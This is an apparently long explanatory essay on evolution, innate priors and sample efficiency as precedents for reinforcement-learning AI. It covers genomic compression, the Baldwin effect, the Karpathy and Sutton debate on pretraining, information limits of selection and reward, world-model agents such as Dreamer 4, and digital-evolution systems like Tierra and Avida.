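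The compressed photograph networks started ahead but then learned no faster than networks with random connections. A g-network trained on digits made it slightly harder to learn to recognise clothes. One trained on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the original connections would have. Using only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, so most of the general knowledge seemed to be in the early layers, which detect simple visual features.

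*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the idea to recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into itself. On two tasks, networks generated from a small genome had much simpler connections than directly trained ones but did as well, and they coped better as the tasks became harder.

These experiments show that compact rules for working networks exist, but not that natural selection could find them. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks by gradient descent, and in each round they copied what the p-network had learned back into its genome, which doesn't happen in animals. Their best compression ratio is also far below 600,000. Larger networks may compress further, though, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label.

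### What fits in a genome

A wiring rule can be short even if the brain is large. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to lay out a grid of any size. If the cortex consists of many copies of one small circuit, as neuroscientists have long speculated, the genome needs to encode that circuit only once.

Learning rules can be short too, because the same rule can apply to every connection. In Zador's extreme example, the rules of Go and an instruction to find the network that plays it best briefly describe a very complicated network. But that network still has to be found, and animals would have to repeat the search in every generation.

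Innate rewards are a third possibility. Patel remarks in an interview with Adam Marblestone, the researcher who thinks AI has neglected evolved rewards, that a reward function can be a single line of code, so even a thousand would take up little space. Marblestone cites surveys of the mouse brain, which found many more types of cell in the older regions that produce innate responses than in the cortex. He suggests that a hard-wired reflex, such as flinching from a spider, needs special cells so that the right neurons connect to one another, whereas a region that learns can repeat a few types many times. If he is right, much of the genome's information about the brain specifies reflexes and rewards, and relatively little specifies the learning system. This is still a guess, because nobody knows exactly what most of these cells do.

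*The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to a compressed model of the organism, which lineages encode over evolutionary time and each individual decodes as it develops. The compressed version is under a gigabyte, so engineers might be able to write something equivalent by hand, as Steven Byrnes expects. But a short description can be hard to find. A six-digit code is short, yet someone who doesn't know it may need a million attempts to open the lock.

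### How learning can guide evolution

The Baldwin effect, in which learned behaviour gradually becomes innate, may help to explain complex instincts. If half an instinct is useless, it is hard to see how selection could build a whole one step by step. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin suggested that learning could supply the missing parts. An animal that inherits part of a behaviour and learns the rest can do better than one that never manages it, so the genes for the inherited part spread. Learning takes time and involves mistakes, so selection then favours animals with less to learn.

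Hinton and Nowlan simulated the effect in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). As Turney describes it in *How to Shift Bias*, the simulation has 1,000 animals, each with 20 possible connections in its brain and one gene for each connection. A gene can be 1 (correct), 0 (incorrect) or ? (left to learning). In the first generation, a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are question marks.

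The brain is useful only if all 20 connections are correct, and 19 are no better than none. An animal tries random settings for its question marks, up to 1,000 times in its life. If it succeeds after i guesses, its fitness is

F = 1 + 19(1,000 − i)/1,000.

An animal born with every connection correct has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1.

Without learning, selection cannot favour partly correct genes. A random set of genes has a one in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) chance of being entirely correct, and every other set is equally bad. With learning, an animal that has nine correct genes and eleven left open to learning has 2,048 combinations to try and a 39% chance of finding the right one in its lifetime. With ten of each, it has 1,024 combinations and a 62% chance, so selection can favour the additional correct gene. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) describes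 this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

Hinton and Nowlan ran the simulation for 50 generations. The incorrect genes quickly disappeared, leaving about 55% correct genes and 45% question marks. An animal with this mixture has an expected fitness of about 11.6, compared with about 1 without learning.

The remaining question marks are a problem for the claim that learned behaviour becomes innate. An animal with five of them needs 32 guesses on average, which gives it a fitness of about 19.4, so it would gain little by being born with the answer. Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, argue that the original simulation showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. They ran the model many more times, continuing each run until every animal had the same genes or the correct set had become impossible. The whole population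 ended up with all 20 correct genes in 16.7% of runs with learning, compared with an estimated chance of about 9 in 100 million without it.

This is strong evidence that the effect can happen in the model. The effect is strongest when learning is neither too hard nor too easy, at about 250 guesses per lifetime. If animals can learn the answer with little effort, selection hardly favours those born knowing it.

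In the model, learning reduces the number of animals needed to solve the problem, but not obviously the number of guesses. Fifty generations of 1,000 animals, each making up to 1,000 guesses, could produce 50 million guesses at a problem with about a million combinations. Learning still helps in nature, because an attempt at something takes far fewer resources than producing and raising another animal. In a computer, testing a guess may take about as much computation as testing a new genome, so an engineer can't count on the same benefit.

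Hinton and Nowlan point out two other limits of the Baldwin effect. It matters only where selection would struggle without it, and biologists disagree about how common such cases are. The animal must also be able to recognise when it has found the right settings. This ability has to exist before the effect can begin, so learning cannot have supplied everything that is innate.

A defender of reward maximisation can answer the objection about the zebra by counting the experience of the zebra's ancestors as well as its own. Zador himself describes evolution as a kind of reinforcement algorithm whose signal is the number of offspring. On this view, innate knowledge is a problem only if the precedent is one animal's learning rather than evolution. An engineer who starts with a blank learner then also needs a substitute for evolution.

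### What people bring to a video game

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much prior knowledge helps adults play a video game. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, collects a key and reaches a door. They changed how things looked without changing the layout or the solution. They recruited 120 people online for each version, who could play only once and didn't know the goal.

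| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks hidden among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background that looks like ladders and platforms | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every ladder and platform looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
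| All these visual cues removed | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people explored almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25. Play was also limited to 30 minutes, so the average of 20 minutes may understate the difficulty.

These players still knew that things fall down and that the left arrow key moves a character left. Violating either expectation in the original game, by turning the screen on its side or reversing the keys, raised the time to about three minutes. The researchers also made a version that had no visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled keys. They found it extremely hard, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. Players in every version presumably also knew that games have goals, and that moving up or to the right often means progress.

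The researchers compared people with a reinforcement learner that had an added reward for curiosity, using a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 key presses with normal graphics and 6,500 with unfamiliar ones, while the program needed about 4 million either way. In further tests, hiding the meaning of objects, the objects themselves or the usable surfaces made no significant difference to the program. This suggests that people did worse because they could no longer use what they already knew, not because the pictures were more complicated. The program slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike. It then took nearly twice as long, probably because its type of network has a built-in tendency to treat similar image patches the same way.

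Even with unfamiliar graphics, the program needed about 600 times as many key presses as people did. People may have been better learners, or the knowledge they could still use may have helped them a great deal. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

It also doesn't show how much of the players' knowledge came from evolution. Some of it must have been learned, since nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues observe that the most useful knowledge in the game was the kind that appears earliest in childhood. Babies of two months already expect objects to move as connected wholes, while quick and accurate recognition of particular objects usually comes at 18 to 24 months. This fits the idea that evolution supplies a basic notion of objects, but babies could also have learned it in their first two months.

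Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game before they found rewards hidden elsewhere. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

If a learner needs a good starting point and nobody can rerun evolution, engineers have to get one from somewhere else. Andrej Karpathy thinks they already do, through pretraining. He argued this on 1 October 2025 in *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025), a response to Sutton's September interview with Patel, *Richard Sutton*. He developed the argument later that month in his own conversation with Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*.

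Karpathy says that Sutton wants to build animals, with a single algorithm that learns everything from experience. Karpathy would be delighted if this worked, but he doesn't think animals work this way, and he gives the newborn zebra as a counterexample. Engineers don't know how to repeat evolution, but they can train a network to imitate what people have put on the internet, which also produces a system with a lot of built-in knowledge and some intelligence. He therefore calls pretraining "crappy evolution" and the resulting systems ghosts instead of animals.

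His own career provides some evidence. In OpenAI's early years, he worked on an agent that was supposed to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse. It pressed keys and clicked more or less at random, and rewards were too rare for it to learn from. Researchers now build such agents on top of language models, whose training gives them enough knowledge to succeed some of the time. This is a good practical argument for starting with a prior, because an agent can't learn from rewards it never receives, but it doesn't show that the prior has to come from human text.

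Sutton denies that pretraining provides a prior at all. He says prior knowledge is a first guess about the truth, so there must be some way to find out what the truth is. In reinforcement learning, the right action is the one that brings reward. A language model that imitates text has no goal in the world, and during a conversation it gets no feedback on whether it said the right thing. Sutton also argues that animals don't learn by imitating correct examples. Babies wave their hands and move their eyes without anyone showing them the right movements, and "Squirrels don't go to school". In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that methods relying on human knowledge eventually lose to methods that make better use of computation, and he expects language models to lose in the same way.

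The argument about truth works against pretraining alone, but less well against pretraining followed by reinforcement learning. Once a model earns a reward for a correct proof, its first guesses can be right or wrong. Patel raises this point, and Sutton replies that mathematics is a special case, because an agent can learn about the physical world only by seeing the consequences of its actions. The argument about babies doesn't explain the zebra, which learned to run neither by imitation nor by trial and error. The argument from history is about which method will eventually work best, so it could be correct even if pretraining is the best start today.

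Patel objects to Karpathy's comparison for a different reason. He says evolution gives us "the algorithm to find the knowledge", whereas pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. The amounts of information involved support his view. The 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3 takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, about 180 times the size of the human genome, and engineers can pass all of it on to the next stage of training. Zador made a similar point in 2019 about transfer learning, in which engineers reuse a trained network for a new task. They usually copy most or all of its connections, while animals pass on only what fits in the genome.

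Karpathy largely accepts this, but he replies that pretraining gives a model general abilities as well as knowledge. These include in-context learning, in which a model works out a new task from the text it is given, without changing its parameters. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core", because he thinks models rely too heavily on what they remember. The result would be closer to what a genome provides. Shrinking a network may not be enough to achieve this, since the compressed networks of Shuvaev and colleagues started with more skill but didn't learn faster.

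Much of the knowledge in human text was never in anyone's genes. Patel gives Sutton the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of seal hunting in the Arctic. Making the bait, finding the seal and preparing the meat safely involve too many steps for one person to work out, so each generation copies its elders. Sutton agrees but considers such copying a small addition to learning by trial and error.

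In this respect, pretraining resembles culture more than evolution. But a child who copies an elder was born with a brain that could already learn, while a language model starts with random parameters and has to acquire both knowledge and the ability to use it from the same text. Zador had already noted that training a neural network has to accomplish what both evolution and individual learning do in animals, and he suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for it as "supervised learning".

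## How much experience the comparison implies

Natural selection took hundreds of millions of years to turn the first simple brains into human ones, but a person learns to walk, talk and reason in about two decades. Evolution and individual learning are both precedents for an artificial learner, and they suggest very different amounts of experience. Silver and colleagues don't choose between them and offer no guarantee of sample efficiency, so their conjecture is consistent with a learner that needs a few years of experience or one that needs longer than the age of the Earth.

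The amount of experience depends on what counts as one sample. Baum's count is the largest possible because it includes every creature that has ever lived, but our ancestors are a tiny part of that. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations in the 500 million years since complex brains appeared. If 10,000 animals bred in each generation, roughly the human breeding population 200,000 years ago, our ancestral populations contained a trillion lives. Earlier populations were probably much larger. By comparison, one person is awake for about 420 million seconds in the first 20 years of life.

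| What counts as one sample | Samples needed to produce an intelligent adult |
| --- | --- |
| The life of any creature | 10³⁰–10⁴⁰ |
| A life in our ancestral populations | at least about 10¹² |
| A generation of our ancestors | about 10⁸ |
| A waking second of one person's life | about 4 × 10⁸ |
| One childhood | 1 |

An engineer who starts with a random network and gets only one score per lifetime is in the same position as evolution, while one who starts with something like a newborn's brain needs only a childhood's worth of experience. Most real projects are somewhere in between, and knowing how much information a learner can get from each sample helps to place them.

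### Bits per generation

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Worden gives the example of a species in which half the animals have blue eyes and half have brown. If only the blue-eyed half survives to breed, selection has settled one such question, and the species has gained one bit. More generally, if each pair has N offspring and two of them survive, the gain per generation is at most about

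log₂(N/2) bits.

Four offspring per pair allow 1 bit and sixteen allow 3.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura had reached a similar limit decades earlier. In *Genetic load of a population and its significance in evolution* (1960), he started from the fitness a population loses while better genes replace worse ones, and calculated a gain of about 0.29 bits per generation. He estimated that higher animals had accumulated around 10⁸ bits (12.5 megabytes) since the start of the Cambrian period.

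A more generous calculation gives 75 megabytes (6 × 10⁸ bits), assuming one generation a year for 600 million years and a gain of one bit per generation. This would require half of all offspring to die because of their genes and none through bad luck, and mutation could not destroy anything that selection had already gained. The total would also have to cover immune systems, livers and everything else in the body. Purely for illustration, Worden allots brains a tenth of a bit per generation, which limits the design of any animal's brain to about 10 million bits.

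On this accounting, very little of the brain's design can be specifically human. Human brains have been growing rapidly for about two million years. At 20 years per generation and one bit per generation, that is 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. Worden concludes that we share about 99% of our brain's design with other primates, and that most of the difference comes from having more of the same circuits.

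### How sexual reproduction raises the limit

The physicist David MacKay disputed the one-bit limit in 1999. In his model, a genome is a list of G bits, each good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation, and then the less fit half dies. The population gains at most about one bit per generation if variation comes only from mutation, but around √G bits if parents also mix their genes. For a genome of 100 million bits, that is around 10,000 times as fast.

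In a population with random genomes of G = 100 million bits, the number of good bits has a standard deviation of √G/2, or 5,000. Keeping the better half of the population raises the average by 0.8 standard deviations, or about 4,000 good bits. Without sex, these gains soon stop because everyone descends from the same few successful genomes, and further improvement depends on new mutations. With sex, the mixing of genes restores most of the variation in each generation, so selection can keep improving thousands of positions at once.

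*The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) reports the same square-root relationship. It adds that sex lets a population protect more information from mutation. If each position in the genome mutates with probability μ per generation, selection can maintain about 1/μ positions without sex and as many as 1/μ² with it. An addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, a forum post that had defended a much stricter limit, reports that Wei Dai, a computer programmer, found this inverse-square relationship in his own simulation.

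Worden replies that the effects of real genes don't add up like this. A protein's shape is not a sum of separate contributions from each letter of DNA, and a chain of chemical reactions fails if a single enzyme is missing. He imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and evolves in ten stages, each of which raises fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread from one animal in 16 to half the population, so the whole organ takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of only 0.03 bits per generation.

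This argument is convincing for a single organ whose stages have to evolve in order, but less convincing as a limit on the whole animal. Sexual reproduction lets improvements to the eyes, gut and immune system spread through a population at the same time and end up in the same descendants.

A more recent proof explains when each side is right. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, show that a population cannot gain more than

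k × N × C

bits per generation on average. N is the population size, and k is the number of parents that selection chooses for each offspring, which is 1 without sex and can be 2 with it. C measures, in bits, how unequal the animals' fitness is, and it equals 1 when the better half breeds and the rest do not. So the ceiling can be thousands of times higher than Worden's.

A population gets close to that ceiling only when selection on each gene is weak. If selection on one gene is so strong that only its carriers breed, 10,000 successful parents provide the same information 10,000 times. With weak selection on many genes, each parent's success provides a little information about all of them.

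Hledík and colleagues consider a hypothetical case with 10,000 breeding animals, two selected parents for each offspring and C equal to 0.03, which gives a bound of 600 bits per generation. At that rate, 75 megabytes could accumulate in one million generations instead of 600 million. They think this is unlikely, since some selection was probably strong and changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains. But the one-bit limit can in principle be exceeded, so the 12.5 kilobytes for the human part of our brain is not a safe upper bound.

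Sexual reproduction can fill a genome with useful information faster, but it can't increase the genome's capacity of 775 megabytes. Even if the trillion lives of our ancestors had filled all of it, each bit would have taken about 160 lives.

### Bits per attempt

A program that learns only whether it has passed or failed at the end of each attempt is in a similar position to a lineage under selection. If it passes with probability p, the result gives it on average

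H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information.

| Share of attempts that succeed | Average bits per attempt |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 |

At a success rate of 1%, each success gives the program 6.6 bits of information, but each failure gives it only about 0.014 bits, because failure was what it should have expected. Since nearly all of a beginner's attempts fail, it gets little information at the stage when it has the most to learn.

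In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord compares reinforcement learning with pretraining, where a language model can learn from every token (a word or part of a word). GPT-4 chooses from about 100,000 tokens, so specifying one takes roughly 16 bits. A model that has already learned a lot can guess much of what comes next, so it gets only about 3 bits per token for most of its training. With reinforcement learning, a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it finds out whether its answer was right gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, or less than a millionth of a bit per token if the task takes a million tokens.

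Ord warns against reading too much into these figures. They are upper limits, and a model may learn much less. A reward for partial success can carry more than one bit. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a plan worked is usually more useful than knowing the exact wording of a hasty internet comment.

This last point may explain why, despite these figures, reinforcement learning can noticeably improve a language model in as few as ten updates, while ten updates of pretraining achieve almost nothing. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) suggests, speculatively, that every bit of reward is about the task, while most of the information in pretraining is about something else. Its best evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning on the same data, even though imitation gives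 the model a signal on every token and reinforcement learning gives it only one number per attempt.

A few well-targeted bits of information are enough only if the model can nearly do the task already, and they would not be enough to learn a language from nothing. The essay uses this to explain why earlier reinforcement learners, which started with random networks, needed so much practice, and why making those networks larger helped little. It compares making them larger to enlarging a cave that is filling from a trickle of water.

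If this is right, reward works well in the last stage of learning but poorly as the only source of information. That is a problem for the conjecture that a trial-and-error learner could start with almost nothing, unless the learner can get information from sources other than reward.

### Learning from observations

An agent can also learn from what it observes between rewards. Silver and colleagues mention value prediction and model-learning as indirect ways of maximising reward, and both use these observations.

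A value is an estimate of the reward still to come, and an agent can work it out backwards from a reward, as the hungry agents did from the food square. The corridor robot gets 10 for reaching the charger and −1 for any other move. Once it has moved from the fourth square to the charger, it can give the fourth square a value of 10. The next time it moves from the third square to the fourth, it can give the third a value of −1 + 10 = 9, even if someone switches it off before it reaches the charger. A robot that learned only from completed runs would learn nothing from that interrupted run. Working backwards in the same way, the corridor robot can give the second square a value of 8 and the first a value of 7.

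A world model predicts what the agent will observe after each possible action. The agent can check every prediction against what it observes, so it can learn as much from a failed attempt as from a success. A robot that had never reached the charger could still learn that moving right from the second square leads to the third. If it then found out where the charger was, it could plan the route without another trial. It could also practise by simulating runs in the model and learning from the results.

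A child's eyes supply a great deal of data to learn from. In 2006, Koch and colleagues estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second to the brain. Over the waking hours of a 12-year-old's life, allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, that comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits, though much of it is repetitive. The largest training sets disclosed for openly available language models contain about 40 trillion tokens of text, or perhaps 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits.

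An artificial agent that used such a stream well might need far fewer rewards than the figures per attempt suggest.

### From AlphaStar to Dreamer 4

AlphaStar, the program that reached Grandmaster level at StarCraft II in 2019, became a standard example of inefficient learning. It first learned to imitate 971,000 human games, about 18 years of play, and then played against versions of itself. Its published settings imply roughly 13,300 years of self-play, while people can become competitive in less than a year. The training took only 44 days, though, because many copies of the game ran at once, and a young animal cannot gain experience in parallel this way.

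Programs that learn a world model have since needed far less experience. In 2024, Wang and colleagues published EfficientZero V2, which predicts the consequences of its actions, searches through a few promising ones before it moves, and later re-examines old experience using its improved model. They tested it on 26 Atari games, limiting it to 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1, its mean score was 2.43 and its median was 1.29.

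The results varied a lot between games:

| Game | EfficientZero V2 | Human tester |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crazy Climber | 112,000 | 36,000 |
| Asterix | 62,000 | 8,500 |
| Seaquest | 2,000 | 42,000 |
| Private Eye | 100 | 70,000 |

The program beat the human score in 15 games. It did worst in games where rewards are rare and the player has to explore sensibly to find them. People have an advantage in these games because they can guess what a door or a key is for, as Dubey and colleagues showed by disguising the objects in a game. A model of the world helps an agent learn more from the experience it has, but the agent still needs a way to find informative experience.

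Steven Byrnes, who compares the genome to an engineer's code, doubts that practice inside a world model should count as saving experience when the comparison is with people. AlphaZero learned from about 40 million games against itself. Even if it had needed only 100 of them to learn the rules and could have imagined the rest, Byrnes would still consider the 40 million important. A person playing chess in her head pays little attention to her senses, so imagined games take up some of the waking hours she could spend on real experience. This is a fair point about what makes people efficient, but it matters less to an engineer whose robot breaks when it falls, because practice in a world model avoids that damage. Byrnes agrees that such practice is useful when computation is plentiful and data are scarce.

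Dreamer 4, by Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), takes practice in imagination furthest. It learned a simulator of Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, which is about five months of a person's waking life, and then practised only inside that simulator. It was the first agent to learn from recorded data alone how to obtain diamonds, a task that takes thousands of decisions in the right order. It did much better than earlier systems that used 100 times as much data.

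Dreamer 4 learned most of what it could about the effects of acting even when only 100 of its 2,500 hours of video came with the players' key presses and mouse movements. An agent might therefore learn how the world works mainly by watching, and need relatively little experience of its own. But the people in those recordings already knew how to play. An agent exploring at random would rarely have come across a diamond, so part of Dreamer 4's efficiency comes from the players' earlier experience, which isn't included in the 2,500 hours.

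### The 2026 dispute

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Sutton and Karpathy the year before, argues that AI has made little progress in sample efficiency and has improved mainly because developers supplied more and better data. He calculates that a person who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The leading language models learn from tens to hundreds of trillions, which is between tens of thousands and about a million times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and Patel estimates that self-driving systems need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much experience, even counting the teenager's 16 years in the physical world. Overall, he thinks people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than AI.

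A teenager in a driving lesson can already see, steer a bicycle and predict what a dog will do, whereas many of the programs in these comparisons began as randomly initialised networks. Language models with a good starting point can also learn quickly, often using an unfamiliar notation after one example or a new programming tool after reading the instructions once.

Patel answers that the genome is small, so most of what a teenager knows must still have come from experience. Patel also argues that models still learn inefficiently after pretraining, when they have supposedly caught up with evolution. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language, but AI developers hire hundreds of experts to produce examples for each new skill. In one common method of reinforcement learning, the model also makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at the same problem,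 where a student might make one or two.

The second answer is stronger. Even a small genome can supply structure that greatly reduces the experience needed, but the need for so much further training is harder to dismiss. Some of that need may reflect economics. A company can afford very inefficient training because it can copy the trained model as often as it likes, and until recently it was usually easier to find more text than to learn more from each page.

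Several experiments suggest that language models could learn more from a given amount of text. Training a model on the same text up to four times works almost as well as training it on four times as much new text. In 2025, Yang and colleagues trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had, which gave up to about 60% of the benefit of having 20 times as many real ones. In 2026, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on patterns generated by simple random rules, with no language in them. About 160 million tokens of these patterns prepared it for later training better than 1.6 billion tokens of web text did. It then learned from ordinary text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as a model that had started from scratch. Because the rules contained no facts about the world, the model must have gained something like a tendency to infer hidden rules, which is the kind of prior a small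 genome could plausibly provide.

These gains are real, but they are factors of two or ten, and the gap in Patel's comparison is a factor of thousands or more.

### What a larger model could save

Size may also explain why people learn from less data than models do. The human brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, while Patel puts the leading models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Larger models generally need less data to reach the same performance, so a network as large as a brain might come closer to human data efficiency.

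The possible saving can be worked out from a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, in what became known as the Chinchilla paper. It predicts a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that no model can avoid, and A and B are constants. The exponents are α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Adding parameters shrinks only A/N^α, and adding data shrinks only B/D^β.

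Suppose developers have a fixed amount of computation, which is proportional to N × D, and divide it between parameters and data in the best possible way. A 1% increase in either then takes the same amount of computation, so at the best division both must reduce the loss equally. This gives

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β.

The parameter term is therefore 0.28/0.34, or 0.82, times the data term, and together they are 1.82 times the data term.

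With unlimited parameters, the parameter term falls to zero. The data term can then grow to 1.82 times its old size before the loss is back where it started. Since the data term changes slowly with D, this allows a much larger cut in data, by a factor of

(1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

Patel gives the figure as about ten. By the same formula, a brain-sized model, with 20 times as many parameters as today's, would need about 4.5 times less data. The exact exponents affect the result, but not enough to make the explanation work. If both were 0.35, increasing the model's size could reduce the data needed by a factor of at most about 7.

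So making current models larger should not, on its own, close a gap of a thousand times or more. The formula doesn't show that the gap is impossible to close, or that brains must work on a quite different principle, because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to one type of network, which started from random parameters and learned from text in one way. A better starting point or learning method could change the constants, the exponents or both. The formula is also a poor scale for comparing people with machines. It measures how well a model predicts text, and people, including those who can run a business, are worse at that than even the language models of 2022.

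### Deafblind people and driving lessons

The remaining explanation is that children receive much more data than a count of words suggests. Patel estimates that a person takes in the equivalent of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, counting sight, hearing and the other senses. That would make the gap hundreds of times smaller.

Patel and Byrnes both point out that people who cannot see or hear are just as intelligent as everyone else. Byrnes thinks vision accounts for more than 99% of the data the brain receives, and vision and hearing together for more than 99.5%. Yet people born blind and deafblind people become as capable as others at everything that doesn't depend directly on the missing senses. A deaf person who learns language only by signing and reading may also take in far fewer than 200 million words.

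This is strong evidence against the idea that people are intelligent because they process an enormous amount of sensory data. It doesn't show that a few million words would be enough without any senses, because a deafblind child still learns from touch, smell and movement, chooses what to explore, and has people who respond to her. She was also born with a human brain. If she can do without nearly all of the usual data, more of the explanation has to lie in that brain, either in what it contains at birth or in how it learns.

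Byrnes believes that brains use a much better learning algorithm than current AI does, and he has guessed that human-level AI might eventually need only a single consumer graphics card, even for training. He accepts that brains could coherently be seen as just very large networks with good priors, but he thinks this view fits badly with neuroscience and with people's ability to keep learning throughout their lives.

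He also suggests a fair version of the driving comparison, in which a general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then get 30 hours of lessons in a real car. He argues that no existing program could learn to drive this way, because if one could, somebody would have used it instead of collecting the enormous amount of driving data that Waymo and Tesla rely on.

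His opponents reply that the resulting network might be too large for a car. Tesla's current onboard computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, and a brain has thousands of times as many synapses. One opponent gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged version of EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience and a few ordinary improvements, could learn to drive as well as a person. Two years of driving is still several hundred times as long as 30 hours of lessons, and even this opponent thinks that learning to drive the way a teenager does will take a few new ideas.

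## Attempts to repeat the result in simulated worlds

People have been evolving programs since 1961, when researchers at Bell Labs wrote Darwin, a game in which programs competed to stop one another from running. Later researchers have tried both selection and reward in increasingly rich worlds. No experiment that began without human knowledge has reached general intelligence, but several have produced surprising skills, and they stopped for different reasons.

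### Digital evolution

The biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra in the early 1990s. Its organisms are short computer programs whose only task is to copy themselves. Random errors mutate the programs, and Tierra deletes old ones when the computer's memory fills up. Ray began with one program of 80 instructions. Parasites of only 45 instructions soon appeared and reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Schmidgall and Hays (2021) write in *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* that a single ancestor could give rise to tens of thousands of different programs.

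The novelty then levels off (*Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, 2021). *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* estimates the complexity of Tierra's 80-instruction ancestor at about 70, and none of the later programs it lists scores above 44. Novelty probably levels off because Tierra's world is so simple that its programs soon exhaust the possibilities. Shorter programs also copy themselves faster, so selection often favours simplicity.

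In *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, Adami and Brown introduced a similar system in which programs live on a grid and interact only with their neighbours. Researchers later gave extra computing time to Avida programs that could perform logic operations. In 2003 Richard Lenski and colleagues rewarded nine such operations, and the hardest one evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When they rewarded only the hardest, it evolved in none of 50. Selection needed rewards for simpler operations to reach the hardest one, and the researchers had to supply those rewards.

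Starting evolution seems easier than keeping it going. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment with no fitness function, in which random programs interacted until some could copy themselves. But copying doesn't guarantee novelty. *The Self-Replication Phase Diagram* (2026) covers 262,144 sets of rules for grids of cells that change according to their neighbours. Whether a set of rules allowed self-copying patterns had almost no correlation (−0.002) with how much visual novelty it produced, as scored by a computer model.

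Researchers disagree about what is missing. *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2015) points out that Tierra and Avida stop programs from overwriting one another, so the programs never have to evolve ways to maintain themselves. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) says there is still no full consensus on what "open-ended evolution" means. *Case Study of Novelty, Complexity, and Adaptation in a Multicellular System* (2024) suggests that the difficulty of reproducing such evolution reveals "profound philosophical or scientific blind spots" about how it happened in nature. If so, engineers can't yet be confident that they can supply everything evolution needed besides its objective.

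### Survival without a reward

Schmidgall and Hays tested whether survival and reproduction alone could produce skill in standard reinforcement learning test environments. In their simplest experiment, organisms live in a row of 32 cells. Each is a small neural network that balances a pole on a cart and dies if the pole falls too far. At every step, it has some chance of putting a slightly altered copy of itself into a neighbouring cell, if that cell is empty. Nothing ranks the organisms, but those that live longer leave more copies. The first 200 organisms survived for about 100 steps on average. After about 300 organisms, one appeared that never dropped the pole, and its descendants soon filled the row. This took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

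In the Atari games, the results depended heavily on how the researchers defined death. In one version of Pong, an organism died when it lost a point. The population found a paddle position that made the computer opponent always return the ball to the same spot, so the rally never ended. In another version, organisms also had to win points regularly to get energy, and they found a position that let them score repeatedly without losing a point. Space Invaders ends when the last alien dies, so organisms shot all the aliens but one and then dodged the remaining alien's fire.

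The method also worked for some harder tasks. A simulated cheetah that gained energy by moving forwards evolved to run about as well as one trained by reinforcement learning. In the tank game BattleZone, organisms had to destroy enemies to eat, and they destroyed a median of 102 over five lives. That is comparable to many published results, though several reinforcement learners do better.

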